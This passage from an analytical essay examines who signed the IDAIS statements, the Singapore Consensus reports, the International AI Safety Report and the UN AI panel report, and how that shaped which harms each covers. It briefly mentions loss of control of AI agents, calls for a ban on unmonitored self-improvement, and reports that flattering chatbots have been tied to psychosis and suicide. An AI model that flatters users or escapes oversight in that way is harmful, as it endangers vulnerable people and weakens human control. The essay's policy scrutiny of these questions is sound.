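| Elsewhere | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 0 | – | 6 |
| Place unclear | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 | – | 8 |
| University | 11 | 11 | 22 | 11 | 32 | 12 | – | 24 |
| Nonprofit or research institute | 7 | 8 | 3 | 15 | 41 | 13 | – | 53 |
| Company | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 19 | 3 | – | 22 |
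| Government | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 21 | 0 | – | 18 |
| Sector unclear | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 4 | – | 3 |
| Computer science or AI | 9 | 11 | – | 13 | – | 10 | – | – |
| Law, policy or social science | 5 | 3 | – | 7 | – | 6 | – | – |
| Ethics | 0 | 1 | – | 1 | – | 0 | – | – |
| Field unclear | 5 | 10 | – | 12 | – | 16 | – | – |

The rules classify some participants oddly. Dan Hendrycks counts as a company participant in April 2025 because the Singapore organisers listed him under xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In Shanghai three months later, he counts as the head of a nonprofit. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs, is classed as "unclear" because IDAIS gives no post for her.

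The organisers' records also differ slightly. IDAIS marks Conor McGurk, a co-founder of the Safe AI Forum, as a Ditchley Park signatory, but he isn't on CHAI's list of 19. The copied website's Venice list omits Ya-Qin Zhang and Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, although IDAIS marks both as signatories. The IDAIS counts could therefore be off by one or two.

Even so, some differences are too large to be errors. Chinese institutions accounted for about a fifth of the names at Ditchley Park and nearly half in Beijing and Shanghai, so the balance depended a good deal on where people met. University staff made up 22 of the 25 *Science* authors but only 24 of the 120 contributors to the second Singapore report. Many of the other 96 also do research, but for institutes, companies or governments that may have their own interests in the result.

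The fields are the least reliable part of the table, but among people whose field is clear, computer scientists outnumber everyone else combined. The *Science* paper may have had the broadest authorship for its size, since its authors included the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman.

### The people who recur

The four IDAIS statements with signatory lists carry 109 signatures from 58 people, half of whom signed only once. Seven people signed all four. Bengio, Russell, Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the series, Adam Gleave heads FAR.AI, which helped to organise the first meeting, and Fynn Heide runs the Safe AI Forum. The seventh, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, was the only one who was not a convener or an organiser.

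The *Science* authors bring the total to 74 people, and the Singapore contributors bring it to 242. The seven lists contain 367 entries, and the total of 242 assumes that entries with matching names and institutions refer to the same person. London adds nobody new because its four named participants were already counted.

| Person | Main institution | Texts, out of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Université de Montréal and Mila, a Quebec AI institute | 8 |
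| Stuart Russell | University of California, Berkeley | 8 |
| Ya-Qin Zhang | Tsinghua University | 8 |
| Andrew Yao | Tsinghua University and Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | 7 |
| Xue Lan | Tsinghua University | 6 |
| Dawn Song | University of California, Berkeley | 6 |
| Adam Gleave | FAR.AI | 6 |
| Gillian Hadfield | University of Toronto, later Johns Hopkins | 5 |
| Fynn Heide | Safe AI Forum | 5 |

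These totals count everyone who attended in London as having taken part in its statement. Yao is missing only from the first Singapore report. Xue, a scholar of public policy, is missing from Ditchley Park, and he may or may not have been in London.

Bengio, Russell and Zhang had a part in all eight texts, so the texts often agree because the same people were repeating their views. Agreement among them, for example about loss of control, is therefore weaker evidence that they are right than agreement among eight separate groups of experts would be. The Singapore reports are better evidence of wide support. They have 197 contributors between them, 168 of whom didn't sign any of the four IDAIS lists or write the *Science* paper, though contributing to the reports is a weaker commitment than signing.

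### Who convened, drafted and paid

Russell founded CHAI, one of the partners in the Ditchley Park meeting. Heide and McGurk helped develop that meeting and later founded the Safe AI Forum, according to FAR.AI's page *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. The forum started in 2023 as a "fiscally sponsored" project of FAR.AI, which lent it legal status and handled its money. It became independent in the second half of 2024. Gleave then joined its board in a personal capacity to provide continuity (*Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025)).

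These organisations chose their subject before they invited anyone. Safe AI Forum's *Our mission* describes the aim as responsible governance "to reduce catastrophic risks". Someone who thought discrimination mattered more could have accepted an invitation but would have had little hope of changing the topic.

Some of the signatories work for the organisations that hosted the meetings. In Shanghai, eight of the 32 signatories worked for the Safe AI Forum, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute or the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the three organisations that ran the meeting. In Beijing, five of the 25 came from the forum or its partner, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Many of them are researchers with every right to an opinion, but they don't count as invited outsiders.

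IDAIS says that the Safe AI Forum takes no money from corporate AI laboratories. One of its funders is the Packard Foundation, a Californian charity, whose *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records grants for the dialogues of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. The foundation filed the second grant under "Democracy, Rights, and Governance", although the statements hardly mention rights. These grants probably don't cover all the costs, since each meeting needs flights, hotels, interpreters and staff.

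Singapore's government convened the other two meetings through the Infocomm Media Development Authority, which regulates and promotes the country's digital industries. In 2025, two of the five writing coordinators worked at the authority, and the others were Max Tegmark, Sören Mindermann and Stephen Casper.

In 2026 two outside organisations took on much of the work: Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing, and the Future of Life Institute, which had written the pause letter. Of the 12 people Casper and Mindermann list as writing coordinators or secretariat, five came from the Singapore authority, three from Concordia AI and two from the Future of Life Institute. The other two were Casper and Mindermann themselves. Brian Tse, Concordia AI's founder, and Tegmark, the institute's president, also sat on the steering committee. Tegmark was listed under the Massachusetts Institute of Technology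 (MIT) in 2025 and under the Future of Life Institute in 2026, so the institute's role is clearer in the 2026 list.

The Singapore government had a broader and more commercial purpose than the Safe AI Forum. Its web page on *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says it wanted research that would help build "a trusted ecosystem for AI use". *The Singapore Consensus* (2025) adds that trust gives "maximal space for innovation while avoiding backlash". A small state that expects to use a lot of foreign AI has good reason to want both trust and innovation. It also has a reason to care about harms that deter ordinary customers, such as chatbots that encourage self-harm.

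### Companies the proposals would regulate

Few company employees signed the IDAIS statements, but those who did were mostly senior. In Beijing they included Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. Tian Tian, chief executive of the Chinese company RealAI, signed in Beijing and Shanghai. Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie, signed in Venice, and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the developer StepFun, signed in Shanghai. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed in Venice and Shanghai.

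The table understates these ties because it uses only the first post. Ya-Qin Zhang is a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. Song founded the software company Oasis Labs, and another *Science* author, Trevor Darrell, co-founded Prompt AI. When Hendrycks signed in Shanghai as director of the Center for AI Safety, he was also advising xAI and Scale AI. Jaan Tallinn, whom the 2026 Singapore report lists under the Future of Life Institute, was an early investor in Anthropic. So the forum can refuse money from AI laboratories and still have their staff and advisers among its signatories.

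Nobody on the four IDAIS lists has a listed post at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or Microsoft, though all four companies had staff among the Singapore contributors in both 2025 and 2026. The Safe AI Forum may not have invited them. But IDAIS signatories also call for governments to register the companies' models and perhaps block their release, whereas Singapore contributors call for more research, in a report that leaves policy out.

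Company leaders can sign for opposite reasons. When the head of Zhipu signs a text that would force Zhipu to prove its models safe, he accepts a burden on his own company, which makes his signature more convincing than that of a professor who doesn't build models. But a large company may welcome expensive rules that its smaller rivals can't afford. Its response when a government proposes the rule would show which reason applied.

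Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, was an ordinary contributor in 2025 and joined the steering committee in 2026. Large AI developers set up his organisation to work on safety together, so the industry now has a seat among the people who oversee the report. This is useful when the report describes how companies manage AI agents, since outsiders know little about that, but more awkward when it discusses why companies fail to use existing safeguards.

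### People who work on ethics and present harms

Zeng Yi, an AI ethicist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed the first three IDAIS statements and contributed to the first Singapore report. He isn't listed on the Shanghai statement or in the second Singapore report. Mary Robinson signed only the Venice statement. Sana Khareghani, who signed at Ditchley Park, was policy lead of Responsible AI UK, a research programme.

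Rumman Chowdhury contributed to both Singapore reports. She founded Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that has the public test AI systems for bias and other faults. Urvashi Aneja of Digital Futures Lab, an Indian group that studies AI's effects on society, joined in 2026. So did two people from the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings companies and civil society together. Neither Chowdhury nor Aneja was on the steering committee or among the writers.

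"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" has four authors, and neither they nor Alex Hanna appear on any of the seven full lists. These five people objected most forcefully to the pause letter. We don't know whether the organisers asked them.

Surprisingly, the 2026 list also has no contributors from the Internet Watch Foundation or UNICEF, the sources of Casper and Mindermann's figures on child abuse imagery. Nor does it have any from an organisation recognisably focused on child protection or mental health. So it is unlikely that specialists in these two harms took part and argued for them. Their promotion probably had more to do with the year's news, or with people who mainly work on other subjects.

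### The two Singapore groups

Only 36 of the 120 contributors in 2026 (30 per cent) had also contributed in 2025, fewer than the half assumed in the earlier example about ratings. The two groups also differed in their make-up.

In 2025, eight of the 15 Chinese contributors were at Tsinghua University, and none worked for a Chinese company. In 2026 there were 22 Chinese contributors, with three listed under Tsinghua, five from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and others from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei. This matters for the claim that rivals agree, because employees of the firms that would have to change their behaviour now took part on the Chinese side too. However, one Huawei employee speaking for himself doesn't commit the company to anything.

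The number of names from European institutions, by contrast, fell from 23 in 2025 to 14 in 2026. The number of officials from outside Singapore fell from 13 to seven. No one came from a US federal agency in either year, though one official came from New York City in 2025. The number of names from Singapore rose from 21 to 32, partly because the 2026 list includes the secretariat.

The leadership changed little between 2025 and 2026. The 14-member steering committee in 2026 included all eight members of the 2025 planning committee, along with Yao, Tse, Meserole, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two people from Singapore. Casper and Mindermann, the writing coordinators in 2025, were lead writers in 2026. If the leaders and writers decide what goes into the report, the new priorities must mostly reflect a change in the same people's views. The newcomers could still have influenced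 the priorities through their comments on the drafts.

### Regions with few or no names

Every IDAIS signatory worked in China, North America, Europe or Singapore, except for four people with no listed post. No signatory had a listed post in India, Japan, Africa, Latin America or the Middle East. The *Science* paper did include two authors from Israel.

The Singapore lists cover a slightly wider range of countries. The 2025 list includes contributors from Japan, South Korea and Australia, as well as Nayat Sanchez-Pi, who represented Inria, France's computing institute, and its Chilean branch. The 2026 list includes two contributors from India and one from G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. No institution on the 2026 list is clearly African or Latin American, though a few small organisations, such as Action Lab, appear without a location. By contrast, the panel of government nominees for the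 *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes members from Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Mexico.

A count of institutions shows who can attend. A research group needs money and contacts to send someone to Singapore for two days, and the places with the fewest AI laboratories tend to have the least of both. The count is a crude guide to perspective, though, because many people at American universities grew up in other countries, and a professor in Nairobi doesn't automatically know what a Kenyan data labeller needs.

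### The case against invitation, and for it

Invited groups may reproduce the views of their organisers. Organisers tend to ask people they know and respect, who often share their concerns, and people who think the subject is a distraction have little reason to spend three days discussing it.

Suppose 90 per cent of AI experts agreed with a statement and the organisers drew 30 of them by lottery. The chance that all 30 would agree is about 4 per cent (0.9 to the power of 30). At 70 per cent support, it would be about 1 in 44,000. So when 30 experts all sign, either nearly everyone in the field agrees, the organisers chose people likely to agree, or the drafters softened the text until nobody objected. Surveys rule out near-universal agreement on most claims about extreme risk.

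Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who signed in Beijing, said there was "remarkable agreement" on AI safety and the red lines, Silicon UK reported. He presumably meant this as good news about the prospects for cooperation, and it may be. But Ord is known for his work on existential risk, and the same agreement would have been more remarkable if the organisers had mostly invited critics of the idea.

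The best evidence for the objection is that the topics changed with the convener, even when some of the same people took part. Bengio, Yao and Zhang contributed to both the London statement and the second Singapore report, four weeks apart, but only the Singapore report took up sexual abuse imagery and mental health. The three already knew about present harms, but each time they worked on the question the host had put to them.

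In March 2026 a group of AI experts, Nobel laureates and former heads of government signed The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026). The statement begins with a government's duty to protect its citizens, then turns immediately to harms that AI already causes, including discrimination and harm to rights and the environment.

The reply is that Chinese and Western scientists can only reach agreement in a small, trusted group. Participants have to be able to say what worries them without it appearing in the newspaper the next day, and each side has to believe that the other is there in good faith. The first Pugwash conference, which followed a 1955 manifesto by Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell, had only about thirty people, Gardels recalls in the magazine of the institute that hosted the Venice meeting. The IDAIS statements have between 19 and 33 signatories.

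It also matters who the Chinese participants are. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, describe Xue as an important outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet, and note that Chinese academics often carry policy ideas to senior leaders. Together with Yao and Fu Ying, he is prominent in the China AI Safety and Development Association, which since February 2025 has represented China in talks with other countries' AI safety institutes. Singer and colleagues found that earlier international meetings and publications had helped to make AI safety a respectable concern in Beijing. An open conference with a thousand speakers would probably not have attracted these people, or let them speak as freely. (Elmgren later contributed to the second Singapore report, which says something about how small this field is.)

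The people in this circle are close enough to the state to pass a message upwards, but Western scientists who reach agreement with them haven't learned what the rest of China's AI researchers think. Singer and colleagues think the government backs the association largely because it wants a place in global discussions, and the association's address and telephone number are both at Tsinghua.

Open processes do not always give catastrophic risks lower priority. Before a United Nations dialogue on AI governance in 2026, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions over six months. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, and most of the other groups put safety first. "Safety" can cover biased software as well as escaped AI, so this only modestly supports the IDAIS agenda,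 but it is evidence against the idea that only hand-picked participants would care about safety.

I think the reply justifies keeping the groups small, but not filling them with similar people. A meeting of thirty could include three people who study discrimination or labour without getting any bigger. Zeng, who studies AI ethics, signed three times, which suggests that their presence wouldn't stop Chinese and American scientists from agreeing about engineered viruses.

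### What a list of names leaves out

IDAIS says Zhou Bowen attended the Shanghai dialogue, but he isn't among the 32 signatories in the copied list. He may have disagreed with a sentence, left early, or thought that the head of a state-backed laboratory shouldn't sign. Bengio and Ya-Qin Zhang are on the list, but the organisers name neither in their short account of prominent guests. They would probably have named Bengio if he had been there, so perhaps he signed remotely.

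The signatures also don't show how much influence each person had. Chen Xin, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, signed three of the four statements, and the table counts each of those signatures the same as Geoffrey Hinton's. Chen may have written half the text or none of it. In Singapore, each contributor is listed on one line, whether they sent twenty pages of comments or only read the draft.

The most useful missing names are those of people who declined to take part. If the organisers invited Emily Bender or Timnit Gebru and they refused, the narrowness of the group was partly the critics' choice rather than the organisers' alone. Readers could tell whether this happened if the organisers published a list of invitations, or even just the number of refusals from each field.

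## Wider panels and the argument over what safety should cover

The organisers of the dialogues and the Singapore conferences chose their own participants. Two bodies that review the evidence on AI for governments were formed differently. National governments nominate the advisers to the International AI Safety Report, and the United Nations (UN) picked its scientific panel from people who applied. Comparing the work of these bodies with the texts from the dialogues and conferences may show how much the choice of participants shaped the agenda.

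### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

Governments at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 agreed to support the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs. Ninety-six experts contributed to the first full edition, published in 2025. Thirty countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD each nominated one adviser. China nominated Zeng Yi, who had signed the first three IDAIS statements, and the United States nominated an official from its Department of Commerce. The same countries and organisations, except the United States, nominated advisers for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which came out in February.

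These advisers only comment on a draft, as companies and civil-society groups also do, and the writers decide which comments to accept. The 2026 edition's 33 writers work mostly at Western institutions. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI is the only one from a Chinese organisation, and none lists an institution in Africa, India or Latin America.

Many of the people involved also worked on the joint statements. Hinton, Russell, Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang were senior advisers to both editions, Mindermann was scientific lead of the first, and Casper wrote for both. Governments therefore chose the project's more peripheral members, while its core group looks much like the one behind the Singapore reports.

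### How the second edition narrowed

The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* had 13 chapters on risks, including one each on bias, privacy, the environment, copyright and market concentration. The 2026 edition has eight, none of them on those five subjects. In his foreword to the 2026 edition, Bengio wrote that after "extensive consultation" the team had limited itself to "emerging risks", meaning those arising at the frontier of AI capabilities. He thought careful analysis was especially valuable there because so much is uncertain. He added that the narrower scope would complement the work of the new UN panel.

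That division of labour makes sense, but in February 2026 the UN was still appointing its panel, which first met in March and published nothing until July.

Some writers left as the scope changed. Deborah Raji, who has audited face-recognition software for bias, and Emma Strubell, who has measured the energy that language models use, wrote for the 2025 edition but not the 2026 one. The change in scope probably came first, and the team then had less need of people who study bias or energy. Electricity still appears in the 2026 edition, but mainly as a possible limit on the growth of AI.

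### Labour, privacy, abuse imagery and autonomy

The writers kept the chapter on labour and reported that about 60 per cent of jobs in advanced economies, and 40 per cent in emerging ones, include tasks that AI could do or help with. Studies in Denmark and the United States found no effect on overall employment, but several others found that employment had fallen among young workers in the most exposed occupations while older colleagues kept their jobs. On one freelance platform, writing jobs fell by 2 per cent in the four months after ChatGPT's release, and writers' monthly earnings fell by 5.2 per cent. The chapter doesn't mention the people who label training data.

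Privacy no longer has its own chapter and is now discussed as something other measures could harm. For example, a company could identify AI-generated images by keeping a record of everything its model produces, but that record would also show what users had asked for.

On sexual imagery, the writers had better figures than the second Singapore Consensus, which gave victim numbers only for children. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2 per cent said someone had used AI to make intimate images of them without consent. The writers also explained why labels are a poor remedy. In one study, people recognised only 21.6 per cent of AI-generated videos even with warning labels, up from 10.7 per cent without them.

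The chapter on human autonomy covers a harm that is not among the eight on the three-level scale, though it overlaps with mental health. Autonomy means the ability to set goals that reflect one's values and to act on them. People might lose some of it by relying on AI instead of thinking for themselves. In one clinical study, doctors became worse at spotting tumours without AI after working with it for several months. In an experiment with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort.

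The same chapter covers emotional dependence on chatbots. OpenAI's data suggest that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 490,000 people, show signs of psychosis or mania, but the writers found no clear evidence that chatbots *cause* any particular mental illness. Five months later, Casper and Mindermann wrote in the second Singapore Consensus that flattering chatbots had led to psychosis and even suicide. Casper worked on both texts, though other people may have written these passages. The second text is more assertive, which suits a list of priorities meant to persuade someone to act, while a review has to weigh the evidence.

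### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied through an open call. The Secretary-General proposed 40 names based on expertise, discipline, region and gender, and the General Assembly appointed them. The panel has 19 women and 21 men, and no nationality has more than two seats. Members serve as individuals and must disclose conflicts of interest. They elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs.

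The United States objected to the panel, although two Americans sit on it. The US representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" (Euronews, 2026).

Eight members come from African countries and four from Latin America and the Caribbean, regions with no known IDAIS signatories. The comparison slightly favors the UN because it lists members by nationality, while the earlier count grouped signatories by employer. For instance, the UN lists Hoda Heidari under Iran, but the 2025 Safety Report gave her institution as Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh.

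Panel members wrote the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) in about three months, meeting once in person for three days and more than 60 times online. They describe it as a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse in full. A comprehensive report will follow in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026) press release.

Evidence reviews rarely recommend specific research, so the three-level scale doesn't suit them. The table instead shows how much space each review devotes to the same eight harms.

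| Harm | Safety Report 2025 | Safety Report 2026 | UN panel 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | own chapter | no chapter | part of a chapter |
| Labour | own chapter | own chapter | part of a chapter |
| Privacy | own chapter | no chapter | part of a chapter |
| False information | own chapter | own chapter | own chapter |
| Sexual abuse imagery | part of a chapter | part of a chapter | part of a chapter |
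| Mental health | no chapter | part of a chapter | part of a chapter |
| Environmental cost | own chapter | no chapter | part of a chapter |
| Concentration of power | own chapter | no chapter | own chapter |

The UN panel is the only one of the three to cover all eight harms, but it does so, along with much else, in under fifty pages of text. It often gives a harm a few sentences, and it gives discrimination little more.

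The members treated privacy and discrimination as human rights issues. They warned that AI lets governments and companies watch whole populations, and that companion chatbots collect intimate details from lonely users. On abuse imagery, they repeated UNICEF's figure of 1.2 million children and added that the Internet Watch Foundation had assessed more than 8,000 AI-generated images and videos in 2025. Casper and Mindermann had reported a 26,000 per cent rise in videos without giving a starting number. If both figures describe the same material, there were at most about 30 videos in 2024, even if nearly all 8,000 items were videos (8,000 ÷ 261), and the percentage is so large because the count started close to zero.

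On labour, the panel reported a relative fall of about 15 per cent in employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, and almost no effect in Denmark. It took this as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. The comparison is weak because only the American figure is limited to young workers. The Safety Report noted that a study of overall employment in the United States found no effect either. More usefully, the panel pointed out that most of this research comes from rich countries and formal jobs, while two thirds of the world's workers live elsewhere. It also wanted further study of the AI supply chain, including data labelling.

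Some of the present harms that the panel described are missing from the eight-harm scale. For example, machine translation into or out of Tigrinya, which has seven to nine million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A patient could die of such a mistake even if nobody meant any harm.

The panel still covered extreme risks. Its members wrote that science offers no guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and that reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. The largest gap is military AI, because the General Assembly limited the panel to non-military uses. The members therefore could not discuss autonomous weapons, which might otherwise have ranked high on their list.

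### The Rome Declaration and AIR Net

In July 2026, more than 200 people met at the Pope's summer residence near Rome to discuss AI and nuclear war. They included Nobel laureates, nuclear specialists, religious leaders and staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Clarke, 2026, *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*).

The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's declaration, *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), called for a treaty to keep nuclear launch decisions under human control, a coordinated slowdown of frontier AI, and a ban on fully automated self-improvement by AI systems that nobody can monitor and halt. It also supported the UN panel.

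On the three-level scale, the Rome Declaration names labour, false information and concentration of power, and the other five harms are absent. The 2023 pause letter has the same ratings for all eight. The Rome participants raised these harms largely because of how they might affect peace. For example, they expected mass job loss to sharpen competition between nuclear powers. So although they came from many professions and faiths, they kept to the subject the organisers had brought them together to discuss.

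The International Research Network on AI Development and Governance (AIR Net) began in November 2025, with Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge as co-chairs. Its 30 expert members include philosophers, psychologists and lawyers, and they represent a wider range of disciplines than any IDAIS meeting. Some come from Brazil, Russia and Kenya, though 22 work at institutions in mainland China or Hong Kong.

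AIR Net's *The Role and Mission of Researchers in AI Development and Governance* (2025) is among the least specific of these texts. Its signatories wrote that researchers should guard ethical boundaries, advise governments, and listen to the public. Although the group included ethicists, they didn't mention discrimination, deepfakes, or engineered viruses, and on the environment they wrote only that AI brings opportunities and challenges.

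### Whether wider selection explains the difference

The UN panel had the most open selection and covered present harms most fully. This seems to support critics of selection by invitation, but the two editions of the Safety Report suggest that a panel's remit explains its coverage better than its selection does. Nearly the same governments nominated advisers to both editions, and Bengio chaired both, yet four of the eight harms lost their chapters because the team changed its remit. The wide selection of advisers didn't prevent that decision, whatever they thought of it.

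In the UN's case, the effect of the remit can't be separated from the effect of how the members were chosen. The General Assembly wanted a balanced panel and also told it to study the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI in general. Forty hand-picked computer scientists with the same instructions would probably also have written about jobs and privacy.

The kind of document also affects what it covers. A review can include another paragraph on privacy without taking anything out, but adding a topic is harder for a group that has to agree on a handful of red lines. A fair test would give differently chosen groups the same task, such as asking each of the UN panel's 40 members and each London signatory to name the five AI risks that most need research. Their answers would show much more about the effect of selection than their published texts do.

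Membership does seem to affect what a panel writes within its remit. The United Nations panel's passages on neglected languages cite papers co-written by two of its members, Anna Korhonen and Tuka Alhanai, and its explanation of why chatbots produce fluent falsehoods comes from an essay by another member, Bernhard Schölkopf. Experts draw on what they know, so a panel without anyone who studies African languages might never have heard about the insecticides.

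Bengio's role in so many of these bodies also complicates the comparison. He was involved in all eight joint texts, chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. Four other panel members, Heidari, Schölkopf, Teresa Ludermir and Balaraman Ravindran, had also written for the Safety Report or advised on it, and the panel cites it repeatedly. Because of this overlap, agreement between the UN panel and the Safety Report about loss of control is not independent confirmation. But Bengio's involvement does little to explain the differences over present harms, because he helped to lead both the narrowest and the broadest of these efforts.

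### A wide or a narrow meaning of safety

If the remit decides so much, it matters what its writers mean by "AI safety". Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argue for a wide meaning in *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025). They carried out a systematic review, searching the literature by fixed rules instead of picking papers they already knew, and then followed references from one paper to the next. They found a large body of work on practical faults in existing systems, much of it about robustness and interpretability. They see this research as continuing the ordinary safety engineering that made aircraft and hospitals safer.

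"AI Safety for Everyone," a paper by Balint Gyevnar and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, argues that tying AI safety to existential risk may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons, lead the public to believe that safety is only about extinction, and make people who doubt the predictions of extinction resist safety measures they would otherwise have welcomed. Kasirzadeh later wrote for the 2026 Safety Report, the edition that left out bias and privacy, so people who hold this view can still work on narrower projects.

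The review is good evidence that the field is broader than its reputation. It gives the critics of 2023 only limited support, because research on present faults often has little to do with the harms they described. For example, a method that stops a sticker from confusing a self-driving car is safety research on an existing system, but it does not help a tenant whom a scoring program has wrongly rejected. The review also describes only what researchers have done, which cannot settle what they should do next.

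The case for a separate agenda rests on how bad the worst outcomes would be. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk replied to *Nature*'s editorial of the same year against talk of doomsday. He argued that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. A one-in-a-thousand chance of an event that would kill all eight billion people alive means an expected loss of eight million lives, which is more than enough to justify precautions even though the event would almost certainly not happen. He also asked why people shouldn't care about both short-term and long-term risks.

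Supporters of this view can add that extreme risks are easy to neglect because nobody has yet suffered the catastrophe, whereas victims of present harms can complain, sue and vote. But some of those victims are much less able to seek redress than others. While a bank's customers can usually find a lawyer, a data labeller in Nairobi or a child depicted in a fake nude image often can't.

The arithmetic also justifies only some effort to prevent an unlikely disaster. The "one in a thousand" is a guess, and someone who multiplies a guess by eight billion can justify almost any budget. Nor is the arithmetic a reason to define safety by the disaster. Safety research can cover both rare disasters and smaller, more common harms, just as a fire brigade prepares for a fire that could burn down a whole district and still puts out kitchen fires.

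*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) partly reconciles the two positions by arguing that present AI harms can magnify other existential risks. False information might, for instance, slow a country's response to a pandemic. This gives people who care mainly about extinction a reason to work on present harms that could contribute to a catastrophe. The argument leaves out other harms that concern the critics, such as nudify apps, which ruin lives but probably don't make a catastrophe more likely.

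The two sides still disagree about which work should be called "safety" and get the institutes, conferences and grants that go with the name. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh don't want anyone to stop studying extreme risks, and the reply to *Nature* doesn't dismiss present ones.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

The other unresolved dispute from 2023 is whether attention to extreme risks distracts from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this claim into steps. In one version, talk of existential risk creates hype and investment, which then distract from harms that AI is already causing. Both steps are doubtful. ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the worry, and companies have their own reasons to care about immediate harms that damage their brands. The paper does accept that technology executives who resist regulation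 while promoting self-regulation could distract from present harms.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested whether talk of existential risk distracts the public from AI's immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms, or emphasised its benefits, and then said how worried they were about various risks.

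Participants who read headlines about catastrophe became more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms. They were much more concerned about immediate harms than existential ones to begin with. These results are better evidence than either side had in 2023, and they count heavily against the idea that a frightening headline makes readers forget about bias or lost jobs. They are weaker evidence about the effects of years of exposure to such headlines, since each participant saw only a few.

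It also largely fails to answer the critics' main complaint, because that complaint was about regulators, funders and experts. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but holds that they leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It discusses them alongside an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

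A person can worry more about one risk without worrying less about another. Someone who rates her concern about biased software at 4 out of 5 can read about engineered viruses and raise her concern about those from 2 to 3, leaving the 4 unchanged. But if a foundation with $10 million spends $6 million on viruses, it has only $4 million left for everything else, however worried its directors are about bias. Similarly, the more time a three-day meeting spends on one risk, the less it has for others.

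Even so, funding work on extreme risks doesn't always take money from work on present harms. Research on bias loses nothing if the $6 million comes from a donor who would otherwise have paid for vaccines, but it may lose the full amount if a public research council cuts its programme on fair algorithms to provide the money. Finding out which happens more often would take years of grant records and some idea of what each funder would have done otherwise, which opinion polls can't provide.

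In at least one expert review, new topics clearly displaced older ones. When Bengio's team made room for emerging risks in 2026, it dropped the chapters on bias and privacy, though this doesn't necessarily mean the team cared less about either subject. The UN panel covered both five months later, but much more briefly.

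## What became of the main demands

The joint statements repeatedly call for a fixed share of research money for safety, red lines, outside testing with incident reports, and cooperation between rival countries. Governments and companies met some of these demands between October 2023 and early December 2026. That alone doesn't show that the scientists persuaded them, since a well-publicised break-in can prompt the same actions. A document that cites a joint statement would be better evidence of the scientists' influence.

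### A third of the budget

Both the Ditchley Park signatories and Bengio and colleagues wanted a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety. In October 2026, Bengio and Hinton signed *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community*, whose 420 signatories wanted "more AI safety research" but didn't specify how much.

The *Science* paper estimated that 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications were about safety. That estimate is based on counts largely from before the demand, so it can't be used to judge whether anyone responded.

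Before the Ditchley Park meeting, OpenAI promised in *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) to devote a fifth of the computing power it had already secured, over four years, to research on controlling AI much smarter than people. It disbanded the team responsible in May 2024. The promise covered a fixed amount of computing, so its share of the total would shrink as the company grew its computing power. After tenfold growth, a fifth of the original amount would be 2 per cent of the total.

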